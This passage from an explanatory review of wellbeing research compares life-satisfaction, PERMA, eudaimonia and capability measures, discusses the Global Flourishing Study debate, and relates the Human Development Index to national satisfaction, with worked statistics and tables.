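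Goodman and colleagues also sorted the participants by their scores on seven of the measures, to see whether some were high on meaning and engagement but low on satisfaction, or the reverse. They found three groups: 20% scored high on everything, 51% were in the middle and 29% scored low on everything. This is good evidence that mixed cases are not common, but weaker evidence that there are none, because a handful of people like the monk or the genius would not form a separate group among 517 participants.

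The figure of 0.98 comes from a model in which each measure loads on only one factor. When Goodman and colleagues let every measure load on both factors, the correlation fell to 0.85. One loading was above 1, which often means that a model has too many factors, but leaving out the happiness question fixed this and gave a correlation of 0.86. Relationships grouped with satisfaction, happiness and the two kinds of feeling, while engagement, meaning and accomplishment made up the other factor. If there are two things here, they look more like enjoying life and being busy with something worthwhile than like subjective wellbeing and PERMA.

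Seligman (2018), in *PERMA and the building blocks of well-being*, accepted the data but not the conclusion. He replied that he had never proposed PERMA as a rival kind of wellbeing. In his account, the five parts are the building blocks of wellbeing and all lead to subjective wellbeing, so his theory predicts a very high correlation. He added that the building blocks cannot be identified by statistics alone. Goodman and colleagues had made a similar point about the choice of five, citing a review that found 196 different components of wellbeing in 99 questionnaires, enough to make more than two billion different sets of five.

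### Studies that find separate factors

Gallagher and colleagues compared models with one, two and three broad factors in their students and in a survey of about 4,000 American adults. The three-factor model fitted best, though not by much. Its factors were subjective wellbeing, eudaimonia and social wellbeing, which includes feeling part of a community and contributing to it. Subjective wellbeing and eudaimonia correlated at 0.78 in the adults and 0.92 in the students. The adults were 37 years older on average, but they also answered different questions about satisfaction and feelings, so the difference between the correlations may have nothing to do with age.

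The psychologist Mohsen Joshanloo used the looser kind of model and found much lower correlations. Goodman and colleagues report that his factors for subjective, psychological and social wellbeing correlated at 0.36 to 0.60, and at no more than 0.71 in Dutch, New Zealand and Iranian samples. They object that he relied on this one method. One drawback of the method is that many different pairs of factors fit the same answers equally well, so researchers have to choose among them by some further rule, and the correlation depends on the rule. The strict model leaves less room for such choices but tends to overstate the agreement.

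The number of factors that researchers report can also matter less than it seems. Díaz and colleagues concluded, from the answers of 401 people in Spain, that life satisfaction and Ryff's six dimensions form a single factor. A two-factor model fitted almost as well, with a correlation of 0.77 between the factors. Gallagher and colleagues took a similar correlation, 0.78, as evidence that two factors were distinct.

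Pleasure and eudaimonia may be easier to tell apart as things people seek than as things they experience. Mise and Busseri asked 325 young Canadians about both as general outlooks on life, as motives for doing things and as experiences of wellbeing. The two were most closely correlated as experiences and least closely as motives. For example, someone who takes up the violin to improve herself and someone who takes it up for fun might both end up enjoying it and getting better.

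### One study of all five accounts

Margolis and colleagues thought that the scales in earlier comparisons often matched the philosophical accounts poorly. No one had compared all five accounts, either. They chose or wrote a scale for each:

| Account | What people answered |
|---|---|
| Pleasant feeling | How much they typically feel each of twelve kinds of emotion, including calm ones such as "peaceful/serene" |
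| Life satisfaction | Six statements about their life, three favourable and three unfavourable |
| Fulfilled desires | The six most important things they want in life, and how far they are fulfilling each, from 1 to 7 |
| Eudaimonia | Five statements, such as "I have realized my creative, artistic, intellectual, or athletic potential" |
| Other lists of goods | Sixteen statements about wealth, beauty, sex and social status, such as "When I'm in the room, people listen to me" |

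*Measuring eudaimonic and non-eudaimonic goods in the pursuit of the good life* (Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2022) presents the last two scales. The researchers wanted two lists of goods that differed as much as possible. One contains goods that philosophers stress, such as wisdom, close relationships and creative achievement, and the other contains goods they tend to play down. The researchers left out health, security and autonomy because these arguably belong on both lists. They also left out helping others because it is disputed whether being good makes a person better off. They describe the two ideals as those of a high-minded philosopher and a Las Vegas partygoer, and named the second scale the Rich & Sexy Well-Being Scale.

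All five scales rely on self-reports, which suit life satisfaction better than the rest. Someone in Nozick's experience machine could get the top score for fulfilled desires just by believing that their desires had come true. The desires scale also overlaps with the others. In a first trial with 252 people, the most common desires concerned family, happiness, health, love, money, education and career. A person who lists happiness as a desire and rates its fulfillment 2 out of 7 has in effect answered a question about feelings.

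Three groups completed the questionnaires online: 504 people, 79% of them from the UK; 303 people, 69% from the US; and 406 people, 57% from the UK and 14% from the US. The scale of fulfilled desires was part of two of the three studies. Pooled across the groups, the corrected correlations were:

| | Pleasant feeling | Life satisfaction | Fulfilled desires | Eudaimonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.79 | | | |
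| Fulfilled desires | 0.71 | 0.77 | | |
| Eudaimonia | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | |
| Wealth, looks, sex and status | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

All the correlations are high by the standards of psychology, but none is close to 1. If true scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.62 means that about 29% of people are above the middle on one measure and below it on the other. That share is a third for a correlation of 0.50 and half for two unrelated measures.

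Margolis and colleagues calculated eigenvalues to find out how many factors they needed to explain these correlations. An eigenvalue shows how much of the total variation a weighted combination of the measures accounts for. Each measure contributes one unit of variation, so the eigenvalues for five measures add up to five. If the measures were perfectly correlated, the first eigenvalue would be 5 and the rest 0, and if they were uncorrelated, all five would be 1. The actual values were 3.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The first combination accounts for about 72% of the variation, and each of the others accounts for less than a single measure contributes, which is a common reason for stopping at one factor.

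The single large eigenvalue adds nothing to the evidence from the correlations, because it follows from them. When five measures all correlate to a similar degree, the first eigenvalue is close to

1 + 4 × average correlation = 1 + 4 × 0.645 = 3.58

Any five measures that correlate at around 0.65 would give the same result, whatever they measured. That result also leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained, and the five accounts can differ in that unexplained part.

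They do differ in their correlates. The table gives corrected correlations with several personality traits:

| Trait | Pleasant feeling | Life satisfaction | Eudaimonia | Wealth, looks, sex and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Negative emotionality | −0.79 | −0.62 | −0.47 | −0.45 |
| Psychopathy | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.40 | −0.01 |
| Machiavellianism | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.11 | 0.20 |

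Open-mindedness has little to do with people's feelings but is among the more important traits for eudaimonia, so whether it seems to matter for wellbeing depends on which of the two a researcher measures. Manipulative people score slightly below average on most measures but above average on wealth, looks, sex and status. Margolis and colleagues suggest that such traits may help people get these goods, or that manipulative people may rate themselves generously.

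Some of the contrast over open-mindedness comes from the wording. The questionnaire for that trait covers creative imagination and the eudaimonia scale includes creative potential, so these two unsurprisingly correlate at 0.57. But open-mindedness also includes aesthetic sensitivity, a feeling for art and beauty. It correlates at 0.34 with eudaimonia and only 0.05 with pleasant feeling, even though the eudaimonia list doesn't include a love of art.

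### How 0.98 and 0.62 can both be right

The results depend heavily on which questions a scale contains. Margolis and colleagues also gave two of their groups the 18-statement version of Ryff's scales, which correlated at 0.85 with life satisfaction and 0.76 with pleasant feeling. Their own Riverside Eudaimonia Scale correlated with them at 0.72 and 0.62, in mostly the same people. Ryff's version includes statements about being pleased with one's life and about the demands of everyday life getting one down, so part of it measures satisfaction and mood. The Riverside scale leaves such statements out.

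An even clearer case comes from Margolis and colleagues, who asked participants how satisfied they were with the fulfillment of their desires right after they had rated those desires. The answers correlated at 0.98 with the ratings, which participants had just reviewed, and at 0.93 with life satisfaction. The researchers suggest that people may judge their lives partly by checking whether they have got what they wanted.

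The statistical method matters as well. A factor contains only what its measures have in common. When Goodman and colleagues inferred a single factor from the five parts of PERMA, whatever was peculiar to engagement or to accomplishment dropped out. Spearman's formula, which Margolis and colleagues used, removes random noise but keeps what is peculiar to each scale. Both kinds of result can be obtained from the data of Goodman and colleagues. Engagement and life satisfaction correlated at 0.38, and the reliabilities of the two scales were 0.58 and 0.92. The corrected correlation is therefore

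0.38 / √(0.58 × 0.92) = 0.52

The same calculation gives 0.75 for both relationships and meaning, 0.77 for accomplishment and 0.82 for positive emotion. These figures look similar to those of Margolis and colleagues, yet they come from the same 517 people whose two factors correlated at 0.98. The factor shared by the parts of PERMA is almost identical to the one shared by satisfaction and mood, but a good deal of the variation in each part is not shared with the others.

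This also explains why the two teams disagree about correlates. Goodman and colleagues found that creativity correlated at 0.13 with their subjective wellbeing factor and 0.17 with their PERMA factor. Margolis and colleagues found that creative imagination correlated at 0.23 with pleasant feeling and 0.57 with eudaimonia. Anything specific to creative achievement could not appear in the first comparison, because the PERMA factor captures only what all five parts of PERMA share.

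Sun (2017) notes that psychologists can describe personality by five broad traits or by as many as 240 narrow ones, and that wellbeing can likewise be treated as one score, two types or many dimensions. The narrower scores are better for learning how a music lesson or a pay rise affects people.

### What a correlation of 1 would leave open

Even if better scales showed a correlation of exactly 1 between pleasant feeling and eudaimonia, feeling good and developing one's abilities would still be different things. A survey could measure either one, just as a cook has no reason to distinguish mass from weight, because the two correlate perfectly for objects in a kitchen. But on the Moon, a bag of flour has the same mass as on Earth and a sixth of the weight.

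A perfect correlation between feeling and eudaimonia might depend on local conditions in the same way. People may feel good because they are developing their abilities, or feeling good may give them the energy to develop them, or good health and a decent income may lead to both. A drug that made people content to sit in a chair all day would break the correlation. Hedonists would say the users were doing well, while Aristotle's followers would say they were wasting their lives. The old correlation couldn't settle the dispute, because it would have been the same whichever side was right.

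A correlation also cannot show whether something is a part of wellbeing or a cause of it. If a scientist makes a great discovery that brings her no happiness or satisfaction, she is still better off if accomplishment is a part of wellbeing, but not if it is only a cause. Goodman and colleagues point out that researchers who include accomplishment in their wellbeing score cannot then study whether accomplishment increases wellbeing, because it does so by definition. Some psychologists therefore restrict wellbeing to satisfaction and feelings and treat everything else as a possible cause.

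Seligman's reply raises a similar question about why the five building blocks matter. If they matter only because they lead to satisfaction and good feelings, his theory is close to the one he wanted to broaden. If each is worth having for its own sake, as he also holds, then someone with more meaning is better off in that respect regardless of her satisfaction, and the figure of 0.98 is not evidence against his theory.

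### The dispute between Blanchflower and VanderWeele

The argument over whether wellbeing is one thing or many resumed in 2026 over papers from the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and Hong Kong. In *A critique of eight country studies using the Global Flourishing Study*, the economist Blanchflower (2026) objected to a series of papers that mostly report averages for 68 variables, one country at a time. He suggests that "many of the variables are basically measuring the same thing". He groups life satisfaction, belonging, inner peace, gratitude, meaning and much else under positive affect, and anxiety, loneliness, pain and money worries under negative affect, and writes that two variables might do as well as 68.

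His main evidence is that the variables change with age in similar ways. In the American data, the average belonging score rises from 5.89 among people aged 18 to 24 to 8.67 among those aged 80 and over, while the proportion with depression falls from 45% to 9%. Nearly all of the first 34 variables follow one of these two patterns. The main exception is how good people expect their lives to be in five years, which declines with age.

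However, similar age patterns are fairly weak evidence. Older people have more grey hair and more grandchildren, but among people of the same age the two may be almost unrelated. The United States is also a favourable example for Blanchflower. VanderWeele notes in *Exploring the Nuances of Well-Being* that Americans' ratings of their physical health follow the same age pattern as their life satisfaction, which isn't true in many other countries.

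Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist who helps lead the survey, replied with eight co-authors in *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson et al., 2026). They call flourishing "irreducibly multidimensional" and describe groups that score higher on some parts of it and lower on others. People in richer countries rate their lives more highly on average but report less meaning. Adults who remember abuse or neglect in childhood do worse on most measures, but they volunteer more, give more to charity and experience beauty more often. VanderWeele and colleagues also say that some people report both many symptoms of depression and high life satisfaction. VanderWeele raised this point with Blanchflower in correspondence, and Blanchflower replied that it was not correct.

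Blanchflower's research suggests that at least two variables are necessary. *Not Flourishing* (Blanchflower and Bryson, 2025) uses one index of favourable answers and another of unfavourable ones for Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK. In a survey conducted by interviewers, the unfavourable index declined with age, but the favourable one had no such clear pattern. In an internet survey of the same countries, both indexes showed wellbeing rising with age. Whether the two indexes agree therefore depends partly on how researchers contact people, and VanderWeele and colleagues accept that this also affects their results.

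VanderWeele and colleagues report a few clear exceptions, which are enough to refute the claim that all the variables measure one thing. Some of these exceptions depend on defining flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, which includes volunteering. On a narrower view, a survivor of abuse who volunteers a great deal may be admirable without being any better off, and the finding is then about moral character rather than wellbeing. Meaning is harder to exclude because it is on most lists of what is good for people. However, the finding about meaning compares countries, and does not show that the people with the most meaning in any one country are dissatisfied.

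The exceptions also do not show that researchers need all 68 variables. Blanchflower complains that the papers never explain which variables matter most or which to believe when they conflict, a complaint VanderWeele calls "perhaps reasonable". VanderWeele draws lessons from the survey about the declining wellbeing of young people, the role of religion, the mixed effects of adversity and the different ways countries flourish, but he expects that other researchers would choose different ones.

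## Capabilities: what people are able to do and be

Scales of life satisfaction, feelings and flourishing all concern how a person's life is going. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in the 1980s that it also matters what other lives the person could have chosen. Researchers have since written questionnaires about people's options, and the scores correlate with life satisfaction at about 0.45 to 0.7. But these questionnaires may measure only what people believe they can do, rather than what they can do.

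### Fasting and starving

Sen uses "functionings" for what a person does and is, such as eating well, being healthy or belonging to a community. A capability is something a person is really able to do or be, whether or not they choose it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of a fasting man and a starving woman who are equally undernourished. Their functionings are the same with respect to food, but only the man is able to eat.

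Anand, Santos and Smith (2008), in *The measurement of capabilities*, set out Sen's formal account. In his account, happiness depends on the functionings a person achieves, in a way that differs from person to person. A person's advantage is the set of all combinations of functionings they could have chosen. Sen uses combinations because some options exclude others. A single mother may be able to take a full-time job or be at home when her children finish school, but not both.

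Income is only a rough guide to what people are able to do and be. In a town without ramps, a wheelchair user can reach fewer places than a person who earns the same salary and can walk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* treats such differences in what people can do with the same resources as a main reason for looking at capabilities.

People disagree about whether an unused option makes someone's life go better. A hedonist can hold that the fasting man is better off than the starving woman because he is calm and she is frightened, giving no weight to the meals he turns down. Anand and colleagues discuss the right to vote, which may be worth having even for people who never vote and would feel happier if others decided for them. The right could be good for those people, or it could be valuable because freedom matters for reasons other than wellbeing.

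### Nussbaum's list and Sen's objection

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed ten central capabilities that she argues every government should secure: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. Al-Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, explains why she asks governments to secure capabilities rather than functionings. Some people reasonably choose to forgo certain functionings, by fasting, staying celibate or giving up leisure for work. Governments also cannot force anyone to be healthy, to play or to love, but they can provide the opportunity.

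Sen declined to endorse a fixed list of capabilities. He thought that an evaluation should not exclude kinds of information in advance, and that which ones matter depends on the place and the purpose. He wanted public discussion, rather than theorists, to settle the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting gaps in his approach deliberate.

Anyone who writes a questionnaire has to fill those gaps, and different methods produce different lists. Interviews with members of the British public led to five capabilities: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. *An initiative to develop capability-adjusted life years in Sweden (CALY-SWE)* (Meili, Månsdotter and colleagues, 2022) reports six, chosen after consulting a panel: finances and housing, health, social relations, occupations, security, and political and civil rights. Because the British list omits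 political rights and the Swedish list omits enjoyment, the two could rank the same people differently even if everyone answered accurately.

### Satisfaction among people with few options

A woman whose parents took her out of school at ten, and who has never had money of her own or travelled without permission, might still rate her life 8 out of 10 because she compares it with the lives of the women around her and long ago stopped wishing for anything else. Philosophers use the term "adapted preferences" for wishes that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances. *Can capabilities be self-reported?* (Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues, 2013) describes Sen's concern that people who expect little from life will under-report their problems.

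The woman really is satisfied, so her 8 is an accurate measure of her satisfaction, but Sen claims that her satisfaction is a poor guide to how well off she is. A measure of fulfilled desires would have the same weakness, as with the monk who grew up in his monastery. A good measure of capability would give the woman a low score.

But adaptation can arguably restore much of a person's wellbeing, as when someone loses a leg and after a few years enjoys life as much as before, despite having fewer options. Anand and colleagues accept that many people would regard some adaptations as healthy, and note that there is no agreed account of how much weight to give adaptation. They also report that many utilitarians would have policy prioritize only the disadvantages people don't get used to, while defenders of capabilities reply that women getting used to unfair treatment at work is no reason to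 let it continue.

This affects how to interpret a correlation between the two kinds of measure. Two life-satisfaction scales ought to agree because they are meant to measure the same thing. Capability measures are supposed to disagree with satisfaction in cases like the woman's, so neither has to be wrong when they do. If they mostly agree anyway, that is more informative than agreement between two satisfaction scales.

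The adaptation argument predicts high satisfaction with low capability, mainly among people who have few options. It does not explain why someone with money, health and a choice of careers might be miserable, so we should not assume that adaptation explains every low correlation.

### The ICECAP-A questionnaire

For a long time, most researchers measured functionings as a stand-in for capabilities. Health economists then developed the ICECAP-A, a questionnaire for adults based on the five British capabilities. Each question has four possible answers. *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* (Al-Janabi, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested it on 418 British adults interviewed at randomly chosen addresses.

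| Capability | Highest answer | People who chose it, out of 418 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | I am able to feel settled and secure in all areas | 120 |
| Attachment | I can have a lot of love, friendship and support | 252 |
| Autonomy | I am able to be completely independent | 191 |
| Achievement | I can achieve and progress in all aspects of my life | 75 |
| Enjoyment | I can have a lot of enjoyment and pleasure | 154 |

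The answers combine into a score from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability), with weights from a survey of the British public.

The researchers predicted 97 associations and found 67 of them. For example, people with financial worries reported less stability, and people who had trouble washing or dressing reported less autonomy. These results would be equally likely if the questionnaire measured functionings instead of capabilities. As a harder test, the researchers asked three questions about freedom and checked whether the answers correlated more closely with the ICECAP-A than with health or happiness. They measured health with the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The table lists the correlations.

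| Statement about freedom | ICECAP-A | Health (EQ-5D) | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life is full of opportunities | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| What happens to me is out of my control | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| I can do the things in life I want to do | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The ICECAP-A has the stronger correlation each time, but only the gap between 0.54 and 0.30 is statistically clear. Noise could account for some of the smaller gaps, because the happiness question had just three possible answers. By Spearman's formula, noise could explain the large gap only if the happiness question were less than a third as reliable as the ICECAP-A. The wording may be a better explanation, because "I can do the things in life I want to do" is practically a capability question.

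Capability scores are related to health scores but don't measure the same thing. *An analysis of the complementarity of ICECAP-A and EQ-5D-3 L* (Keeley, Coast and colleagues, 2016) found a correlation of 0.49 between ICECAP-A, which measures capability, and EQ-5D-3L, which measures health, in 442 British patients with knee pain. The ten questions formed two factors, with an absolute correlation of 0.52 between them. One factor covered physical health, and the other covered four of the five capabilities together with anxiety and depression. The fifth capability, autonomy, was split between the two factors.

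### Correlations with life satisfaction

Several teams have given people both the ICECAP-A and the Satisfaction With Life Scale. Baji, Farkas and colleagues (2020), in *Capability of well-being*, surveyed a representative sample of Hungarians and compared the results with those Linton and colleagues obtained in Germany and the UK. *Measurement properties of the ICECAP-A capability well-being instrument among dermatological patients* reports results for people with skin conditions.

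| Group | Satisfaction With Life Scale | Single 0–10 satisfaction question |
|---|---|---|
| 1,568 Hungarian adults aged 18 to 64 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Skin patients | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| German adults | 0.66 | – |
| British adults | 0.68 | – |

Baji and colleagues report a reliability of 0.86 for the Hungarian ICECAP-A and 0.85 for the British one. If the Satisfaction With Life Scale has a reliability of 0.85, the corrected correlation is 0.53 in Hungary and 0.80 in the UK. If the scores follow bell curves, about a third of Hungarians and a fifth of British people would be above the median on one measure and below it on the other.

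Part of the difference probably comes from who took part. The average Hungarian score was 0.89, and the highest answer was the most common one for every capability except achievement. With so many scores near the top, there was little variation to correlate with other measures. Linton and colleagues combined healthy people with patients, which spreads out the scores and tends to raise correlations. The corrected British correlation is as high as the one Margolis and colleagues found between life satisfaction and pleasant feeling.

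The correlation can also be high for older people. Hackert, van Exel and Brouwer (2019), in *Does the ICECAP-O cover the physical, mental and social functioning*, tested a version of the questionnaire for over-65s on 516 people in the UK. Its scores correlated at 0.72 with the Satisfaction With Life Scale and at 0.67 with Cantril's ladder.

Capability questionnaires agree more closely with one another than with measures of life satisfaction. In *Comparing the measurement properties of the ICECAP-A and ICECAP-O instruments*, Hungarians aged 50 to 70 answered both questionnaires, and the scores correlated at 0.82. Neither questionnaire correlated with the Satisfaction With Life Scale at more than 0.47. Some of the 0.82 is shared-method error, since the question about independence has the same wording in both questionnaires, but the gap between the correlations is large.

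Autonomy has the weakest link to satisfaction, at 0.17 in Hungary and 0.28 among the skin patients. It also has the weakest link among Ryff's six dimensions, although by autonomy she meant making up one's own mind, and the ICECAP-A question is about being independent. The ICECAP-A question about enjoyment is close to one about pleasant feelings, so some agreement with happiness and satisfaction is built into the questionnaire.

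### Longer lists of questions

Five questions cannot cover everything a person might be able to do. Anand and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 British adults, using more than 60 questions arranged under Nussbaum's ten headings. Some of the questions distinguish people who choose not to do something from people who can't. For example, one asked whether people ate fresh meat, chicken or fish at least twice a week, and the researchers counted those who chose not to as able to do so.

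The researchers then removed questions that did not help to predict life satisfaction until 17 were left. Together with two controls for employment, these questions accounted for 54% of the variation in life satisfaction among the 778 people with complete answers, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.73. This estimate is somewhat too high because the researchers used the same data to select the questions that best predicted life satisfaction. Adding personality, age, sex, income and region raised the variation accounted for only from 54% to 57%.

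But many of the questions are not about options. The two strongest predictors were whether people had recently thought of themselves as worthless and whether they felt they were playing a useful part in things. Both come from the General Health Questionnaire, a screening test for mental distress. Someone who feels worthless is likely to be dissatisfied whatever their options.

The questions that dropped out include those about freedom to express political views and to practise one's religion. Few people would say these freedoms don't matter, but if nearly everyone in Britain has them, they cannot explain why some British people are more satisfied than others. Correlation with satisfaction is therefore a poor way to choose which capabilities to protect.

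In *Exploring the measurement of health related quality of life and broader instruments*, Heijdra Suasnabar, Finch and colleagues (2024) looked for the dimensions behind an even larger set of questions. In December 2020, a representative sample of 1,002 Dutch adults answered 126 questions from six questionnaires, including the ICECAP-A, the EQ-5D and a 54-question scale based on Nussbaum's list. The researchers found twelve factors and compared them with people's ratings of their overall happiness and health from 0 to 100.

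| Dimension | Correlation with happiness | Correlation with health |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological symptoms | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Outlook on life and growth | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Social relationships | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Emotional resilience | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Control over life | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Cognition | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Physical functioning | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Living environment | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Pain | 0.38 | 0.66 |
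| Financial needs | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Access to public services | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Discrimination | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Higher scores are always better, so a high score for pain means less pain. Higher scores on all twelve dimensions are associated with greater happiness, though for some the association is weak.

The number of dimensions, twelve, depends on which questions were asked. Resilience, cognition and discrimination each came from a single questionnaire, so similar wording may be part of why their questions grouped together. The five ICECAP-A questions were spread across four dimensions, whereas most of them had formed one factor in an earlier dataset. Some of the twelve are also probably not parts of wellbeing. Access to public services, for instance, looks more like a cause of it.

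The questions grouped by area of life, not by whether they concerned ability or achievement. "Can enjoy life", "feeling happy" and the ICECAP-A question about enjoyment all belonged to the same dimension. Perhaps people who can enjoy life usually do, or respondents don't notice much difference between the two kinds of question.

### Ability or opinion of ability

Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues asked 34 people in the UK to think aloud while they filled in the ICECAP-A. Most had little trouble. The researchers found errors in 6 of the 170 answers and signs of a struggle in 10. Several people spontaneously separated what they could do from what they did. One woman said she could have a lot of love and friendship but was choosy about company. The word "can" puzzled others. One man wondered whether the question was about being worthy of love, then answered with how much he had.

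In a larger study, Al-Janabi asked 943 people what they were able to do and what they actually did in each of the five areas. The two answers were the same in 86% of cases. Capability was higher in 12%, and in the other 2% the answers were inconsistent, because people reported doing more than they were able to do. About a third of people reported higher capability in at least one area, most often achievement. The respondents were relatives of people who had had meningitis, so they were not typical of the population.

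The 86% might mean that people rarely leave their options unused, or that many gave the same answer twice without much thought. A test with physical tasks supports the idea that people can distinguish what they are able to do from what they actually do when the two differ. In *Better assessment of physical function*, researchers asked some people "Are you able to" do a task and others "Did you" do it. The answers were similar for getting out of bed and walking a block, which most people do anyway. But 72% of the first group said they were able to hammer a nail without difficulty, while only 50% of the second group said they had done so.

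People therefore seem to understand the question, but their answers may still be wrong. In *The ICECAP-A instrument for capabilities*, Rohrbach, Dingemans and colleagues (2021) gave Dutch adults almost the same three statements that the British team had used to measure freedom, and found a correlation of 0.63 with the ICECAP-A. They called the statements a measure of self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their ability to do things, so they treated the agreement as evidence of confidence, whereas the British team had treated similar agreement as evidence of freedom.

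Information from outside the questionnaire gives less support. In the British survey of 418 adults, Al-Janabi and colleagues found no link between people's capability scores and official figures on housing and crime in their area. Those figures describe neighbourhoods and may not reflect any one resident's options, so the lack of a link is weak evidence that the scores are only opinions. In the survey by Anand and colleagues, women who felt vulnerable to assault were less satisfied with their lives. After accounting for that feeling, the researchers found no clear additional link between having suffered violence and life satisfaction.

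Opinions about danger can themselves restrict people. A woman who stays in every evening because she thinks the streets are unsafe has lost something, even if she overestimates the risk. But this does not solve the problem of adapted preferences. The woman who left school at ten may never have thought of the careers she missed, and could sincerely answer that she can achieve and progress in many aspects of her life. Adaptation would then raise both her capability and satisfaction scores, so the two measures would agree in the case where Sen expected them to differ.

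To test his argument, researchers need facts about a woman's life that do not depend on her outlook, such as whether she may own property, has a school she could attend and can leave the house alone. Anand and colleagues observe that it is much easier to find out whether people have the right to vote than whether they would prefer to have it. But such facts cover only some capabilities. Researchers cannot look up, for example, whether a person is able to have love and friendship.

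## Comparing countries instead of people

Lifespan, years of schooling and income are facts that do not depend on anyone's outlook. Governments publish them mainly as national averages, so researchers compare them with national averages of life satisfaction and feelings. People in richer, healthier and better-educated countries rate their lives much more highly, but they do not always have more pleasant feelings and often find less meaning in life. A country near the top on one measure can therefore be near the bottom on another.

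### Correlations within and between countries

Two measures can be related one way among people within a country and another way among country averages. Suppose three people in each of three countries rate how satisfied they are with their lives and how meaningful they find them, both from 0 to 10. The table gives satisfaction first and meaning second.

| Country | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
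|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 3 and 7 | 4 and 8 | 5 and 9 | 4 and 8 |
| Middling | 5 and 6 | 6 and 7 | 7 and 8 | 6 and 7 |
| Rich | 7 and 5 | 8 and 6 | 9 and 7 | 8 and 6 |

Within each country, more satisfied people find their lives more meaningful, and the correlation is 1. But average satisfaction rises from the poor country to the rich one while average meaning falls, so the correlation between the averages is −1. Pooling all nine people gives a correlation of −0.32. All three figures are correct, but it would be a mistake, known as the ecological fallacy, to conclude from the −1 that more satisfied people find their lives less meaningful.

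Correlations across countries can differ from correlations across people because people and countries differ for different reasons. Neighbours have different temperaments, illnesses and marriages, but they live under the same laws and in the same economy. In an average of a thousand people, differences in temperament largely cancel out, leaving mostly what the whole country has in common. Random noise cancels out as well, which can raise a correlation. Kahneman and Deaton found no correlation above 0.31 between Americans' ladder ratings and their feelings the day before. In *Life Satisfaction and the Human Development Index Across the World* (2021), Yin, Lepinteur and colleagues used national averages of similar Gallup questions and found a correlation of 0.55 for pleasant feelings but only −0.27 for unpleasant ones.

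For religion, comparing people gives a different result from comparing countries. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who attend religious services every week score higher on flourishing than people who never attend, in all 22 countries and territories surveyed, although the gap is tiny in India. But *A multidimensional understanding of prosperity and well-being at country level* (Joshanloo, Jovanović and Taylor, 2019) reports that more religious countries are less prosperous (a correlation of −0.72) and have more worry, sadness, stress and anger (0.54). Poor countries tend to be religious, and people there also have more to worry about, so the country-level correlation does not show that religion makes anyone miserable.

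### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index since 1990. Sen helped design it, and its three parts (health, education and income) are rough indicators of what people are able to do and be. The UN converts each part to a scale from 0 to 1 by choosing a floor and a ceiling. For health, a life expectancy of 20 years counts as 0 and 85 years counts as 1. For income, the limits are $100 and $75,000 per person. The education index combines the years of schooling adults have had with the years children can expect.

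Take a country with a life expectancy of 75, an education index of 0.70 and an income of $20,000 a head:

health index = (75 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.846

income index = (ln 20,000 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) = 0.800

Human Development Index = ∛(0.846 × 0.70 × 0.800) = 0.78

Each doubling of income adds about 0.105 to the income index.

The last step multiplies the three parts and takes the cube root, which gives their geometric mean. Until 2009 the UN added the parts and divided by three, which would also give 0.78 here. The two methods differ when one part is much worse than the others. If the education index were 0.30, the old method would give 0.65 and the new one 0.59. The UN made the change so that a country could no longer neglect schools or hospitals and still get a decent score. But few countries have such uneven scores, and Yin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between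 the two versions.

*Human Development Index as a Predictor of Life Satisfaction* (Ngoo and Tey, 2019) compared the index with average life satisfaction in 144 countries. The index accounted for 63% of the variation in life satisfaction, a correlation of 0.79. The index doesn't include people's opinions, so this agreement can't be explained by the same people answering questions for both measures.

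The result also bears on Sen's worry that people adapt to having few options. If they adapted completely, they would be about as satisfied in poor countries as in rich ones. Average life satisfaction was 4.3 out of 10 in the countries with the lowest human development and 7.2 in those with the highest, so adaptation to national poverty is far from complete. A national average could still hide strong adaptation in particular groups, such as women whose families keep them out of school.

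Countries with similar scores on the index can differ widely in average satisfaction. Costa Rica and Georgia both scored between about 0.68 and 0.78, but average satisfaction was 8.5 in Costa Rica and 4.3 in Georgia. Ngoo and Tey could account for part of such gaps with people's satisfaction with their jobs, health and living standards. This explains little, because it leaves open why people in some countries are more satisfied in general.

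### Where the index matches feelings and where it does not

Yin and colleagues analysed 1,623 yearly observations from 155 countries between 2005 and 2018. Before they added controls for population, the index and the year together accounted for 62% of the variation in average ladder ratings, but only 9% of the variation in pleasant feelings and 8% in unpleasant ones. They conclude that the index is a reasonable stand-in for wellbeing when wellbeing means how people judge their lives, but not when it means a country's average mood.

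Fors Connolly and colleagues found no such gap among European countries, perhaps because they used graded questions, whereas Gallup uses yes-or-no ones. But Yin and colleagues also analysed five groups of countries separately, and their results suggest that geography matters more than the type of question. The table's three middle columns give the estimated difference in ladder ratings, in standard deviations, when one part of the index is one standard deviation higher and the other two are the same. The last two columns give how much of the variation the model explains, including the part explained by the year and the population's age and sex.

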